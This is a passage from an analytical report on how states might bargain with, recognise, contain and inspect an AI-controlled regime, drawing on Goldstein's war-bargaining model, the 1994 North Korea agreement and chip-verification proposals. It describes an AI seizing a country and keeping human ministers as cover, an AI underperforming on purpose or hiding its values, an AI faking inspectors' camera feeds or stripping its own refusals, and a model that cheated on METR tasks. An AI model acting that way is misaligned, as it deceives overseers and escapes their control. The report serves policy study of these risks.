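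He compares this with a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse. The gang can sell the goods to a fence, but the fence does not become their legal owner. If the gang overpowers an elected government instead, it can sell the country's oil, and courts around the world will protect the buyer's title. The proceeds pay for the soldiers who keep the new rulers in power, and the debts burden any democracy that follows. The size of the prize also encourages others to attempt a coup.

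Taft's award in the Tinoco case upheld something close to the borrowing privilege, although he refused to enforce a loan that the ruler had kept for himself. Pogge goes further, suggesting that a new democracy amend its constitution to bar future rulers who take power unconstitutionally from borrowing in the country's name, and that an international panel decide whether the ban applies to a government. Lenders would then know the risk in advance.

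A country could adopt a similar clause declaring that it is not bound by any debt contracted when no human office-holder could overrule the AI system. The clause would be most useful after a seizure of power, because in a lawful handover the parliament that gave away control could also repeal the clause, and a nominal human government would deny that it applied.

Leif Wenar, also a philosopher, concentrates on trade. *Blood Oil* (2016) starts from the principle, found in both UN human rights covenants of 1966, that a country's natural resources belong to its people. Wenar argues that rulers can sell them legitimately only if citizens can find out about the sales, discuss them and object without fear. Otherwise, buyers are receiving stolen goods. He wants importing countries to ban such purchases by law. If another country kept buying, those with bans would tax imports from it and hold the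 money in trust for the people whose resources were sold until they had an accountable government.

The Taliban's finances illustrate how much such measures might restrict a regime's funds. The Taliban cannot use most of the reserves, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank do not lend to them, so they have largely lost the borrowing privilege. But they still have the resource privilege and have attracted Chinese mining companies, though Khaleej Times reports that their lack of recognition makes many investors wary. They also tax Afghans more effectively. Domestic revenue reached 19.8% of national income in 2025, and neither Pogge's proposal nor Wenar's would have affected this revenue.

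An AI-controlled regime might earn its income from software and computing services, which are not natural resources. Wenar's argument would still cover the gas, water and minerals that its data centres used, and an importing country could extend its ban to services that depended on them. Enforcing such a ban would be difficult, because a foreign company could resell the services under its own name and there would be no physical shipment to track. His test for a legitimate sale, however, suits an AI-controlled regime well, because even if the regime published every contract and let people criticise it, the people would not really own what was being sold if their objections could not stop a sale.

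### Status, money or chips

Withholding something from a regime only works as pressure if the regime wants it. The Taliban clearly want status. They publish photographs of foreign envoys. Infobae's *Talibanes denuncian que su exclusión del asiento afgano en la ONU* (2026) reports that Mohammad Suhail Shaheen, their choice for the UN seat, complained that other countries were using the seat to exert pressure. But the Taliban have not reopened girls' secondary schools to gain status. They may care more about the ban, or expect to get status eventually without giving anything up. Russia's decision gave them some reason to expect that.

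An AI system might be indifferent to ceremony and still want recognition because it could bring access to the national reserves and immunity for state property abroad, which might include its servers. If humans still governed in name, the ministers might also want invitations and honours. Withholding status is a reasonable default, even if it achieves little, because it is easy to do and does little harm to the population, provided that states still accept records of births, marriages and the like, as the International Court of Justice held for Namibia.

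Money is a worse thing to withhold. The Taliban did not give way when incomes fell by a third, and an AI system that needed neither voters nor many soldiers would have less reason to. It might also notice that foreigners cared more about its population than it did, and let food convoys through only in exchange for concessions. The population's hardship would then give it leverage over the states that had imposed the freeze.

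Chips are probably the strongest lever, but unlike an embassy, they could also make the regime more dangerous. Instead of selling it hardware, outsiders could rent it computing power in their own data centres, month by month. They would then keep the ability to stop, which the United States gave up at Doha when it withdrew its troops. This report later discusses formal models of when such exchanges benefit both sides. A cut-off would still hurt people if hospitals and payments ran on the same machines, so the supplier would have to provide for those separately.

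Nobody could be sure beforehand which of these the system valued most. Negotiators could make small, reversible offers, such as a month of computing or an exchange of envoys, and compare what the system gave up for each. They would have to treat the results with caution, since a capable system might hide what it valued most so that it could concede less to get it.

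## Goldstein's proposal for an AI state: bargaining instead of war

Offers to an AI-controlled regime are worth making only if both sides would prefer a deal to a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, July 2025), Goldstein uses a standard theory of war to ask when humans and AI systems would both prefer a deal. The theory starts from a presumption of peace, because war destroys things that both sides want. He gives three reasons why that presumption might fail with AI systems, and one of his remedies is to give them their own state.

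Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can plan around other people's decisions, and are about as powerful as humanity. They could organise themselves with existing technology, for example by holding online polls to make joint decisions and using cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. A very large company run by AI systems might also grow to rival a state. But he thinks AI systems could fight a war without any government, since a single powerful system or a swarm of copies might be enough.

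Goldstein considers bargaining between AI and humanity. An AI-controlled regime would be a different opponent, because it would rule over humans and face many separate human governments. His arguments still apply to it, though some change.

### Why a deal should beat a war

The theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when both would do better to agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking all the money. Fighting leaves each with an average of $30, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

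Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys part of the prize. Call the prize 1, A's chance of winning *p*, and the fraction that war destroys *d*. A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If each has a 50% chance and war destroys 20% of the prize, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A will therefore accept any share above 0.4, and B will accept any division that gives A less than 0.6. The bargaining range is:

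*p*(1 − *d*) < A's share < 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which would be 0.4 in this example and leave no range. The slip does not damage Goldstein's argument, because the payoffs in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) produce the correct range of 0.4 to 0.6. The width of the range equals *d*, whatever the odds. If A's chance of winning fell to 30%, it could still get a deal, but its share would lie between 0.24 and 0.44.

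All this assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Control of a government looks hard to divide, and Fearon gives the example of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. Powell replies that the sides could avoid the destruction of war by drawing lots, with each side's odds set to its chance of winning the war. He thinks the real obstacle is that the loser might not accept the draw. An AI-controlled regime and its opponents could perhaps divide powers instead, with the AI running the economy and humans keeping the army. They would then face the same problem, because either side might break the arrangement.

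### Disagreement about who would win

The bargaining range disappears if the two sides are too confident of winning. In Fearon's example, if both people feel certain they will win, each expects $80 from the fight, and no split of $100 can give both of them that much.

Smaller errors are enough to prevent a deal. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%. For instance, if humans put their chance at 70% and the AI system puts its own at 60%, they expect to get 56% and 48% of the prize from war, which adds up to 104%.

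Goldstein argues that such disagreements are more likely between humans and AI systems than between states. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so neither side has a record to learn from. Much of the fighting might take place over computer networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to software. AI systems also act far faster than people and can behave unexpectedly in conditions their developers did not test. Many humans may assume that machines will always obey, and so see no reason to bargain with them.

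Even measuring what an AI system can do in peacetime is difficult. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the system completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

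| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Cheating is only one source of uncertainty. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

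Specialists also disagree about what the measurements mean. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. If humans can't agree about systems that companies let them test, they are unlikely to agree with a hostile regime about its chances in a war. Software tasks are also a poor guide to military strength.

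According to Fearon, disagreement alone cannot explain a war between rational states, since they could compare what they know. They don't, because each can gain by hiding weaknesses or exaggerating its strength. An AI-controlled regime might exaggerate its abilities to deter an attack. It might also perform badly on purpose, so that other states feel safe enough to wait while it grows stronger.

Sharing information might not be enough, because Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to analyse the same data differently. Fearon would attribute such a disagreement to limits in someone's reasoning and would not call it a fully rational cause of war. Even so, an inspection could give both sides the same facts and leave them with different forecasts. Goldstein therefore proposes designing AI systems that weigh evidence much as people do, along with better tests, war games and research into how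 the systems reach decisions.

These are sensible measures, but better information does not always favour peace. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to concede that much. Inspectors might find that an AI-controlled regime would be content with secure borders and trade, but they might also find that it meant to keep expanding, which would strengthen the case for attacking it.

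### Power that grows after the deal

Two sides that agree on their present strength can still fail to make a deal if one of them is getting stronger. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to get stronger. More data and computing power tend to improve them predictably, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems can increasingly help to build better ones. A system that promised moderate terms today could demand more once it was stronger, and perhaps nobody could then hold it to its promise.

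To illustrate the problem, suppose humans and an AI system divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The system's chance of winning a war is 10% in the first period and 90% in the second. War destroys 20% of the prize in each period, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps what remains in both periods.

- **If humans fight at once**, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total.
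- **If they bargain**, the most they can get in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the AI system could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it will leave them at most 0.28. Their total is at most 1.28.

Humans therefore do better by attacking, although both sides would prefer a different deal to war. If the system took nothing in the first period and half the prize in the second, humans would get 1.5 and the system would get 0.5, compared with 0.16 from an immediate war. But humans could not count on getting their half in the second period, because by then the system could expect to get 0.72 by fighting.

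The result depends on how far power shifts. If the system's chance of winning rose only to 60%, humans could count on 0.52 in the second period and 1.52 overall, so they would keep the peace. In this example, they would go to war if it rose above 70%. A smaller shift is enough to cause war when the sides expect to go on bargaining indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present. Powell's condition for war is then that the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds *d*. If war destroys 20% of the prize, the chance of winning must shift by more than 25 percentage points from one round to the next.

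The same total increase need not cause a war if it is spread over many rounds. A cap on AI capabilities could therefore help keep the peace without stopping progress, provided it prevented large, sudden jumps. This gives some support to Goldstein's proposals to limit the rate of improvement and to prevent AI systems from improving other AI systems.

METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic, an AI company, between August and October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the work. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR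 found most useful. Other states would probably learn much less about the pace of improvement inside an AI-controlled regime.

The case for attacking early also depends on how destructive the war would be. If it destroyed half the prize instead of a fifth, fighting at once would give humans 0.9 in total, while bargaining could give them as much as 1.55. A preventive war against a country with nuclear weapons, or one whose hospitals and power grid depended on the AI system, would probably be closer to the more destructive case. But Powell describes another motive for attacking, which is that deterring an enemy indefinitely may take more resources than trying to eliminate it. That motive could be unusually strong against an AI ruler, because it would never age or lose an election.

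Fear of a preventive attack can start a war, since the rising side may strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which humans either trust an AI system or try to shut it down, and the system either cooperates or fights. Peace can last if each side expects the other to hold back. But a system that expects an attack has more reason to fight, and once that incentive is strong enough, conflict is the only stable outcome. States that publicly discussed removing an AI-controlled regime while negotiating with it would be taking this risk.

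### Promises that would bind a stronger AI

Some deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein compares them with a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the land also gains an advantage in the next dispute. Similarly, a regime that let foreigners install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who gave up an existing one. Goldstein also sees no obvious compromise over a system's right to improve itself, since even a little improvement would shift power slightly. Small concessions that expire, such as computing power rented by the month, are therefore safer.

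AI systems might be better than humans at making binding promises. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that commit to a bargaining program and let the other side verify it. In the two-period example, if an AI system could prove that it would leave humans half of the second prize, humans would no longer have a reason to attack.

DiGiovanni's model covers bargaining between two AI systems, which can still fail if, for example, one commits itself to demanding 70% and the other to accepting no less than 50%. Humans bargaining with an AI state would also have to confirm that the program they had inspected was really in charge, and that the regime could not replace it after the humans disarmed.

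*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the similar problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not abuse an overwhelming lead in AI. The United States could gain more from breaking a promise than it would lose from any penalty it had accepted. Even rivals who believed its intentions were good might doubt that those intentions would last once it had such power. An AI system's goals could change through retraining as well as through gaining power, so a promise from the current version would be worth little unless it also bound later versions.

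### Why limits on war need symmetry

Once a war has begun, the two sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein describes their choice as a game with these payoffs:

| | The other side limits the war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **You limit the war** | You 0.4, other side 0.4 | You 0, other side 0.3 |
| **You fight a total war** | You 0.3, other side 0 | You 0.1, other side 0.1 |

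Both sides do best if both hold back, but with these payoffs, each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often get this confidence from focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that everyone expects everyone else to choose them. For example, people who are asked to pick the same positive number as a stranger, without speaking, tend to pick 1. In war, coastlines and borders have served as focal points, as has the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

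Symmetry between the two sides makes such limits easier to keep. Each side can spare the other's cities in the hope of the same treatment, and each can answer a violation in kind. AI systems may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare. They may be immune to the weapons that humans most fear, and distance may not protect either side from a cyberattack. If the AI systems ran in data centres inside human cities, an attack on them could kill many people.

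Powell is sceptical of explanations like this. He thinks that if peace and war are both stable and peace is better for everyone, pointing to the worse outcome explains little without an explanation of why the sides end up there. Goldstein has a partial answer, since the absence of focal points helps explain why. He also uses this absence mainly to explain why a war would escalate, and relies on the other two causes to explain why it would start.

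An AI-controlled regime would provide some of the missing symmetry, because it would govern a country with borders, cities and civilians. But those civilians might never have chosen the AI, and it might not value their lives. Threatening to retaliate against its cities would then be cruel and would not deter it.

Goldstein mentions a possible substitute, adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard. Each side would publish a "price list" that matched, for example, every human city with a particular computing cluster. This would at least threaten something the system needed. The threat would work only if outsiders knew where the system ran, and it would be weaker against a system that could copy itself elsewhere.

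### Territory for AI systems

Goldstein's most unusual remedy is for humans to voluntarily create a physical state for AI systems, and he suggests Antarctica as the location. A border would then separate humans from AI systems, and any fighting might stay near it instead of growing into total war.

Goldstein does not discuss recognition, but his proposal gives it a purpose it did not have in the cases of Tinoco or the Taliban. A border can serve as a focal point only if each side knows that the other accepts it. By recognising the AI state, governments would publicly accept its border, and could ask it to accept theirs in return. Recognition would then be one term of a peace agreement, offered before any takeover.

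One advantage of Antarctica is that nobody lives there permanently, so no human population would come under AI rule. But the legal obstacles are considerable, because the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and rules out new territorial claims while it is in force. The treaty's parties would have to change it, though they might want to keep its inspection system, which lets observers from the main parties visit any station at any time.

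Goldstein also suggests that an AI state should be democratic, or that AI systems should become citizens of existing democracies, because democracies almost never go to war with each other. The evidence for this comes entirely from human democracies, where voters may hesitate to start a war because they or their children could die in it. An AI voter that could be restored from a backup would not run this risk. Elections would also mean little if one system could make a million copies of itself before polling day. An AI state would need a rule about which systems could vote, and its neighbours would need a way to check that it followed the rule.

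A further proposal is to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they could trade with humans and would gain more from peace.

### A state, or a pledge to prevent one

The first group of remedies would give AI systems a shared government and territory, but others in the same paper would make an AI state less likely. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it hard to act together, and giving each a strong attachment to an existing human country. He also suggests that the international community could commit to intervening against an AI revolution in a weak state.

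States could combine the two approaches by accepting an AI state founded on empty land with human agreement, and opposing any that AI systems created by seizing an inhabited country. This would give AI systems a peaceful alternative to revolution and protect people from coming under AI rule without their consent.

Even so, granting territory to AI systems would have a serious weakness, because it would shift power towards them. An AI state with its own energy supply and data centres could improve itself much faster than systems scattered across other people's computers. Its human neighbours would want capability limits and inspectors inside its borders, and humans would be reckless to offer a state without these terms. But AI systems might see little value in a state that was restricted in this way.

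The pledge to intervene has problems too:

- **Credibility.** Britain refused to use troops against Rhodesia, a far weaker opponent than an AI system with roughly human-level power would be. A system might well doubt that distant countries would go to war over a weak state.
- **Concealment.** The pledge would give an AI system that took over a country a strong reason to leave human ministers in office, so that no one could easily tell that a revolution had happened.
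- **Abuse.** Powerful states could use an alleged AI revolution as a pretext for invading a weak one, and the pledge alone would not make an invasion lawful.

Goldstein goes further and suggests changing international norms so that strong states could intervene more freely in weak ones, or absorb them. That would certainly do serious harm to small countries, to reduce a danger that may never arise. Helping weak states secure their government systems and data centres would address the same danger with far less risk of abuse.

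### Could AI systems be a permanent population?

Before states could recognise an AI state under the Montevideo criteria, they would have to decide whether it had a permanent population. The convention does not require the population to be human or to reach a minimum size. The drafters in 1933 were obviously thinking of people, but a lawyer could argue that the criterion requires only a stable community in the territory.

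Many AI systems would be poor candidates even on that reading. A company might run a million copies of one system in the morning and a thousand by evening, and it is unclear whether those copies would be a shrinking population or a single resident. Copies that exist for a few minutes to complete a task are hardly permanent. A system would have a better claim if it had run for years on machines in the territory and had its own memories and continuing relationships with other systems there. Human populations also change as individuals come and go, so the lack of fixed membership should not rule out AI systems.

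The founders could try to avoid the problem by bringing in several thousand human technicians. The state would then have an ordinary population, but those people would be living under AI rule and could invoke their own right to self-determination.

States might instead lease territory to AI systems, which would provide a border without requiring anyone to decide what counts as a population. A lease would be easier to end than recognition, which the Montevideo Convention describes as irrevocable. But AI systems would have good reason to distrust a lease, because humans would be the stronger side at first and could cancel it before the systems were able to resist. The commitment problem therefore applies to human promises as well. Because recognition is hard to withdraw, it is risky for states to grant but would be valuable to an AI system. A long lease with penalties for early cancellation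 would be a reasonable compromise, at least until both sides had some experience of how the other behaved.

### When one side is vastly stronger

Goldstein restricts his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. People who step on an anthill do not bargain with the ants, because fighting the ants does them almost no harm. The bargaining range formula leads to the same conclusion. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the prize, humans could expect about 1% of the prize from war and no more than about 2% from a deal. Both sides would still prefer the deal, but the system would lose very little by fighting.

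Peace on such terms might be worth little to humans. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed (its disagreement point). A powerful AI system could make that outcome worse for humans than their situation before AI existed, so both sides could accept an agreement that left humans worse off than if they had never built the system. Mohseni argues that an AI system that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as before only while it depends on what they supply or while they can seriously harm it. Mohseni assumes that both forms of leverage fade as AI improves, but acknowledges that the dependence might last if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

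This complicates the case for slowing AI progress to avoid war. Gradual growth removes the reason for a preventive attack, but humans could still get a smaller share in each round of bargaining until they had almost nothing. To prevent that, states would have to use their early advantage to secure terms they could still enforce when the system was stronger. They might be able to keep control over an AI-controlled regime's supply of chips until the regime could make its own, but they could not enforce its promise to share its wealth in ten years.

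## The 1994 agreement with North Korea: keeping terms with a growing power

In 1994 the United States tried to bind North Korea to terms before it became a nuclear power. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. North Korea promised to freeze the reactors that could have produced plutonium for bombs, in return for oil, two safer reactors and better relations. The freeze lasted eight years. Less than four years after it ended, North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

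The United States had no diplomatic relations with North Korea and offered to establish them in stages as one of the rewards. North Korea had belonged to the United Nations since 1991, so its legal standing was much less in doubt than the Taliban's. Still, the case shows that governments can negotiate a detailed agreement, carry it out and check compliance without exchanging ambassadors.

### Terms and timetable

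Some of the uranium fuel in a reactor turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for use in bombs. North Korea had a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. In 1992 it let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' analysis suggested it had separated more, and North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that might have held waste from reprocessing. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

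That fuel held enough plutonium for four or five bombs. Washington was seeking UN sanctions and considering sending more forces to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and found its leader, Kim Il-sung, willing to accept a freeze. Froscher (2019), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Program*, tells this story from the perspective of a retired CIA analyst and reprints the agreement. Its main steps were these:

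| Step | Who owed it | When it was due | Position in late 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger unfinished reactors | North Korea | Within a month | In force until December |
| Supply heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | United States | Starting within three months | Delivered until December, at first irregularly |
| Reduce barriers to trade | Both | Within three months | Washington eased sanctions in June 2000 |
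| Open liaison offices, and later embassies | Both | As other issues were settled | Never happened |
| Account fully for past plutonium | North Korea | Before key nuclear parts arrived for the new reactors | Not begun |
| Build two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons | A US-led consortium | Target of 2003 | First concrete poured in August |
| Dismantle the old reactors | North Korea | When the new ones were complete | Not reached |

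The spent fuel from 1994 was to leave the country once nuclear parts for the first new reactor began to arrive. Meanwhile, American-funded teams sealed it in canisters, finishing in April 2000.

The consortium, KEDO, depended on governments for its funding. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the $5–6 billion that the reactors would cost. The accord was an executive agreement, but Congress had to approve funds for the oil and was highly skeptical of the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) that oil arrived unpredictably in the first three years because KEDO was often short of funds. The reactors were much further behind. By June 2002, the general estimate was that they would be finished well after 2010, the Congressional Research Service (2002)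 reported.

In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, dated the day before the signing, Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But Congress controlled spending, and another president would take office in 2001. An AI-controlled regime would have the same reasons to doubt a president's promise.

### The uranium dispute

While its plutonium programme was frozen, North Korea was exploring a second way to make a bomb, using enriched uranium. In the late 1990s it obtained centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

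The previous month an American envoy, James Kelly, had gone to Pyongyang and demanded that North Korea dismantle the programme before any further talks. Officials there denied that the programme existed. The next day a more senior official, Kang Sok Ju, seemed to admit that it did, though his words were ambiguous.

Whether this broke the agreement was open to interpretation. The text never mentioned uranium enrichment, but it required North Korea to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had promised not to have enrichment plants. The Los Angeles Times' *An undone deal* reports that American officials later admitted some doubt about the 2002 intelligence. But the programme was real, and in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern centrifuge plant.

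KEDO announced on 14 November 2002 that it would stop the oil shipments, and on 12 December North Korea said it was ending the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed almost day by day. North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day they cut the seals on the pond that held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and by 24 December they had disabled the cameras at the reprocessing plant. The government then told the last two inspectors to leave.

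By the end of June 2003 North Korea had extracted the plutonium from the rods. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

### Was the freeze worth its price?

The plutonium freeze was the agreement's measurable gain. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon several times. In *North Korea Hinge Points* (2021), he and Elliot Serbin estimate that the working reactor could have made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. At that rate, eight idle years kept North Korea from making about 48 kilograms. The figures for the 1994 fuel imply 6 kilograms per bomb, so this would have been enough for roughly eight bombs.

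The two unfinished reactors could have made another 276 kilograms of plutonium a year. That capacity explains why Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that North Korea might have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003 without the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022). His figure assumes that North Korea would have finished both reactors during a famine, so the smaller estimate is safer.

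According to *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2009), the United States contributed $403.7 million to the energy aid, or about $50 million for each year of the freeze. On this basis, Hecker and Serbin argue that the United States gave up a good agreement too soon. They accept that North Korea pursued diplomacy and weapons at the same time. While its plutonium production was frozen, it worked on bomb designs, tested a long-range rocket and sold missiles abroad. But it had no nuclear weapons in 2000, and they estimate that by 2020 it had enough material for about 45, within a range of 20 to 60.

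Critics thought the deal financed a regime that was cheating. In November 1999 nine House Republicans published the North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to the Speaker* (1999). According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, they complained that $645 million of American aid let North Korea put other resources into weapons, and one member called the policy "appeasement and bribery". GAO noted allegations that North Korea had resold some of the oil abroad. On Manyin and Nikitin's figures, about two-thirds of American aid up to 1999 was food, which the agreement did not require. But a government that receives food for its people can spend what it saves on its army, so the objection still has force.

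Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, made a different criticism in *A Nuclear Dilemma*, published in the Los Angeles Times. He argued that North Korea never meant to let inspectors account for its past plutonium, and that the deal broke down because the Bush administration was going to insist on it. The timetable gives him some support. The IAEA had said the work would take three or four years, and KEDO planned to deliver the first key reactor parts in mid-2005. Inspectors therefore had to start by mid-2002 to finish in time, but North Korea had not agreed even to discuss a programme of inspections. North Korea could answer that the agreement required none of this until much of the reactor had been built.

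A confrontation was therefore probably coming, whatever happened over uranium, but that doesn't make the 2002 decision a good one. The CIA thought the uranium plant was at least three years from operating, as Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* records, whereas the rods in the pond could become bombs within months. Washington stopped the oil to punish the uranium work, and so lost its control over the rods, which were the faster route to a bomb. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, had wanted to end the agreement anyway, and later called the uranium intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

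States that caught an AI-controlled regime cheating would face a similar choice. They would do better to decide in advance which rewards to suspend for each breach, so that a secret purchase of chips, for example, did not end the inspections that limited a more dangerous activity.

### What the inspectors could see

The freeze was easy to check because it covered a few large buildings in known places. Inspectors could tell whether the reactor was running, and they could count and seal its fuel rods. They lived at the site, so they knew when North Korean staff started cutting the seals. The inspectors could not stop the staff, but other governments had about six months' warning before the plutonium was ready.

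The rewards also arrived in stages. KEDO could stop the oil at any time, and it would not deliver the nuclear parts until North Korea had accounted for its plutonium. The Clinton administration hoped that the new reactors would eventually make North Korea dependent on American-controlled fuel. But North Korea kept its old reactor in working order and its spent fuel in the country, so it could reverse its side of the bargain too.

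Activity elsewhere in the country was much harder to check. In 1998 American military intelligence concluded that a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a secret plutonium site. North Korea let American inspectors in in May 1999, in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and they found the complex unsuitable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Froscher blames the mistake on analysts who were already convinced that a secret site existed. North Korea was also doing secret uranium work at the time, but the analysts had only scattered evidence of it.

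### Counting chips

Inspecting an AI-controlled regime would be more like inspecting the uranium programme than the reactor. A data centre can look like a warehouse, and the software that governs the country can fit on a few drives. Software can also be copied quickly, unlike fuel rods, so if the regime handed over a copy or let inspectors delete one, the inspectors could not tell how many others there were.

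But software needs chips, which can be counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make chips and developers may be able to spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Future chips might also report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, though a government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

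Scher and Thiergart also consider ways to confirm that known chips are not training a large new system. One is to have operators log what their chips do and rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Another is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips must exchange enormous amounts of data to train a system together but very little to answer users' questions, so a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and only a slow link to everything outside. An AI-controlled regime under this limit could still run hospitals and payments but would struggle to train a stronger successor, which would reduce the danger of a sudden shift in power.

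Their third aim is to make sure that inspectors test the AI system that is actually in use. A secure area on the chip could confirm that the tested system and the one in use have the same code and learned parameters, known as weights. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state, and that tests of AI systems are immature.

They think that verifying many AI agreements is probably feasible, even soon, if governments are determined and grant access. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but physical inspection can often replace them. They were writing about agreements between human governments, and some of their methods would work less well with an AI-controlled one. For example, they expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but few people under such a regime might know what the system was doing, and it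 might be watching those who did. A capable system might also feed false pictures to the cameras. It would be sensible to keep human inspectors on site, as the IAEA did at Yongbyon, with simple seals they could check by hand.

If the regime used computing abroad, inspection could become easier or harder, depending on the host country. If the host supported the agreement, inspectors would need only its permission to visit the chips the regime rented there. If the host sided with the regime, its data centres could become suspect sites like Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be empty, but they might contain what inspectors were looking for. An agreement would therefore have to include the main hosts and chip suppliers as well as the regime.

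### Treaty-following AI

Inspectors could not watch everything, so states might also want the AI system to be unwilling to break its promises. A treaty-following AI is a system that developers build to comply with particular treaties, even if someone orders it not to. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses a similar proposal for the United States. American developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a company wants its AI system to behave. They would then train the system to follow these specifications, for example by reinforcing the answers that people rate highly.

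The main weakness is that training may not produce the behaviour the document describes. Users regularly get AI systems to do things developers trained them to refuse. A system could also learn to respect a border in every test and still cross it in a situation the tests did not cover. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of work, developers could probably make AI systems at current levels of ability refuse to violate international agreements, but that doing so may be extremely difficult once AI is much more capable. An AI system able to govern a country would probably be that capable.

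Even successful training might not last. Anyone with access to a system's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, and an AI-controlled regime would have access to its own. If the system helped to design its successor, the commitment would survive only if the system and every later version passed it on. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out a danger in making a commitment last. Engineers need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and a commitment that nobody can remove could lock in a bad principle as firmly as a good one.

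North Korea's record suggests that a treaty-following AI could also cause disputes by faithfully following its own reading of a treaty. Such a system could have honoured the words of the Agreed Framework in 2002 while enriching uranium. The same kind of dispute ended another deal in 2012. North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles but said that this did not cover satellite launches, which use much the same rockets. It attempted a launch that April, and the United States abandoned the deal. Someone else would need to settle what a treaty with an AI means, because states could hardly leave that to the AI itself.

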